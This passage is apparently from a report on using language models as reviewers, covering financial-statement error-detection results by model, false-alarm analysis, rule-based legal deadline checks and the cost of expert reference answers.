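| Claude Sonnet 4, planted figures rounded | 79.0 | 0 | 89.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0 | 20.9 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.5 | 74.4 | 59.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1 | 51.2 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 95.3 | 52.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 100 | 50.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 100 | 50.0 |

Nine of the 14 models wrongly flagged at least 95% of the unaltered statements, and only Claude Sonnet 4 had a higher balanced accuracy than the 15 rules. In Cisco's accounts, GPT-4.1 added up cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and flagged an error because the company reported $35.0 billion of current assets. The sum was right, but the other $16.8 billion was in items that the statement did not list, such as prepaid expenses. Of GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms, 39 were of this kind, so a calculator would not have prevented them.

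Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score was partly due to how the errors were planted. Planting an error could change $532 million to $534.66 million in a statement that otherwise used whole millions, so the decimals exposed the error. After Panda rounded the planted figures, the model caught 79% of the errors, still with no false alarms. Because the test had only 43 unaltered statements, the model's true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 8%.

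Panda warns that his instructions may have caused some of the false alarms, because their list of relationships included simplified sums that hold only when every item is visible. He wrote a version with an instruction not to assume that every item is visible, but hasn't yet compared the models on it. The newer models may do much better with it, as GPT-5 did on medical notes once its instructions defined what counts as an error. As in the medical tests, there was no author model, so the experiment measures only how well generalists apply their knowledge of accounting.

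Fixed rules can also handle part of a legal review. Karp and colleagues had models extract dates, fees and similar facts from 101 procurement cases, and GPT-4.1 was right about 98% of the time. Ordinary code then worked out whether the appeal met the formal requirements. In the exam case, the ten-day deadline for appealing fell on Saturday 3 May. The law moves such deadlines to the next working day, so an appeal on Monday 5 May was in time. A calculation like this can't settle the dispute over Article 107.

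### What a reference answer costs

Krumdick and colleagues' experts needed about an hour to write, clean up and verify each question with its answer, or roughly 160 hours for the finance set. That much work is practical when many models answer the same question, because an hour comes to ten minutes per answer with six answers and six seconds per answer with 600. Exams and benchmarks reuse each question this way, which is why they can give reviewers good references.

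An accounting rule takes even less expert work, because an expert writes it once and a program can apply it to every company. A reference answer covers only one question, and a client's question or a new dispute usually comes up only once. To write a reference for a new legal case, an expert has to decide the case. Having the expert check a model's answer instead might save time, but for a single new answer, that check is the job the reviewer was supposed to take over.
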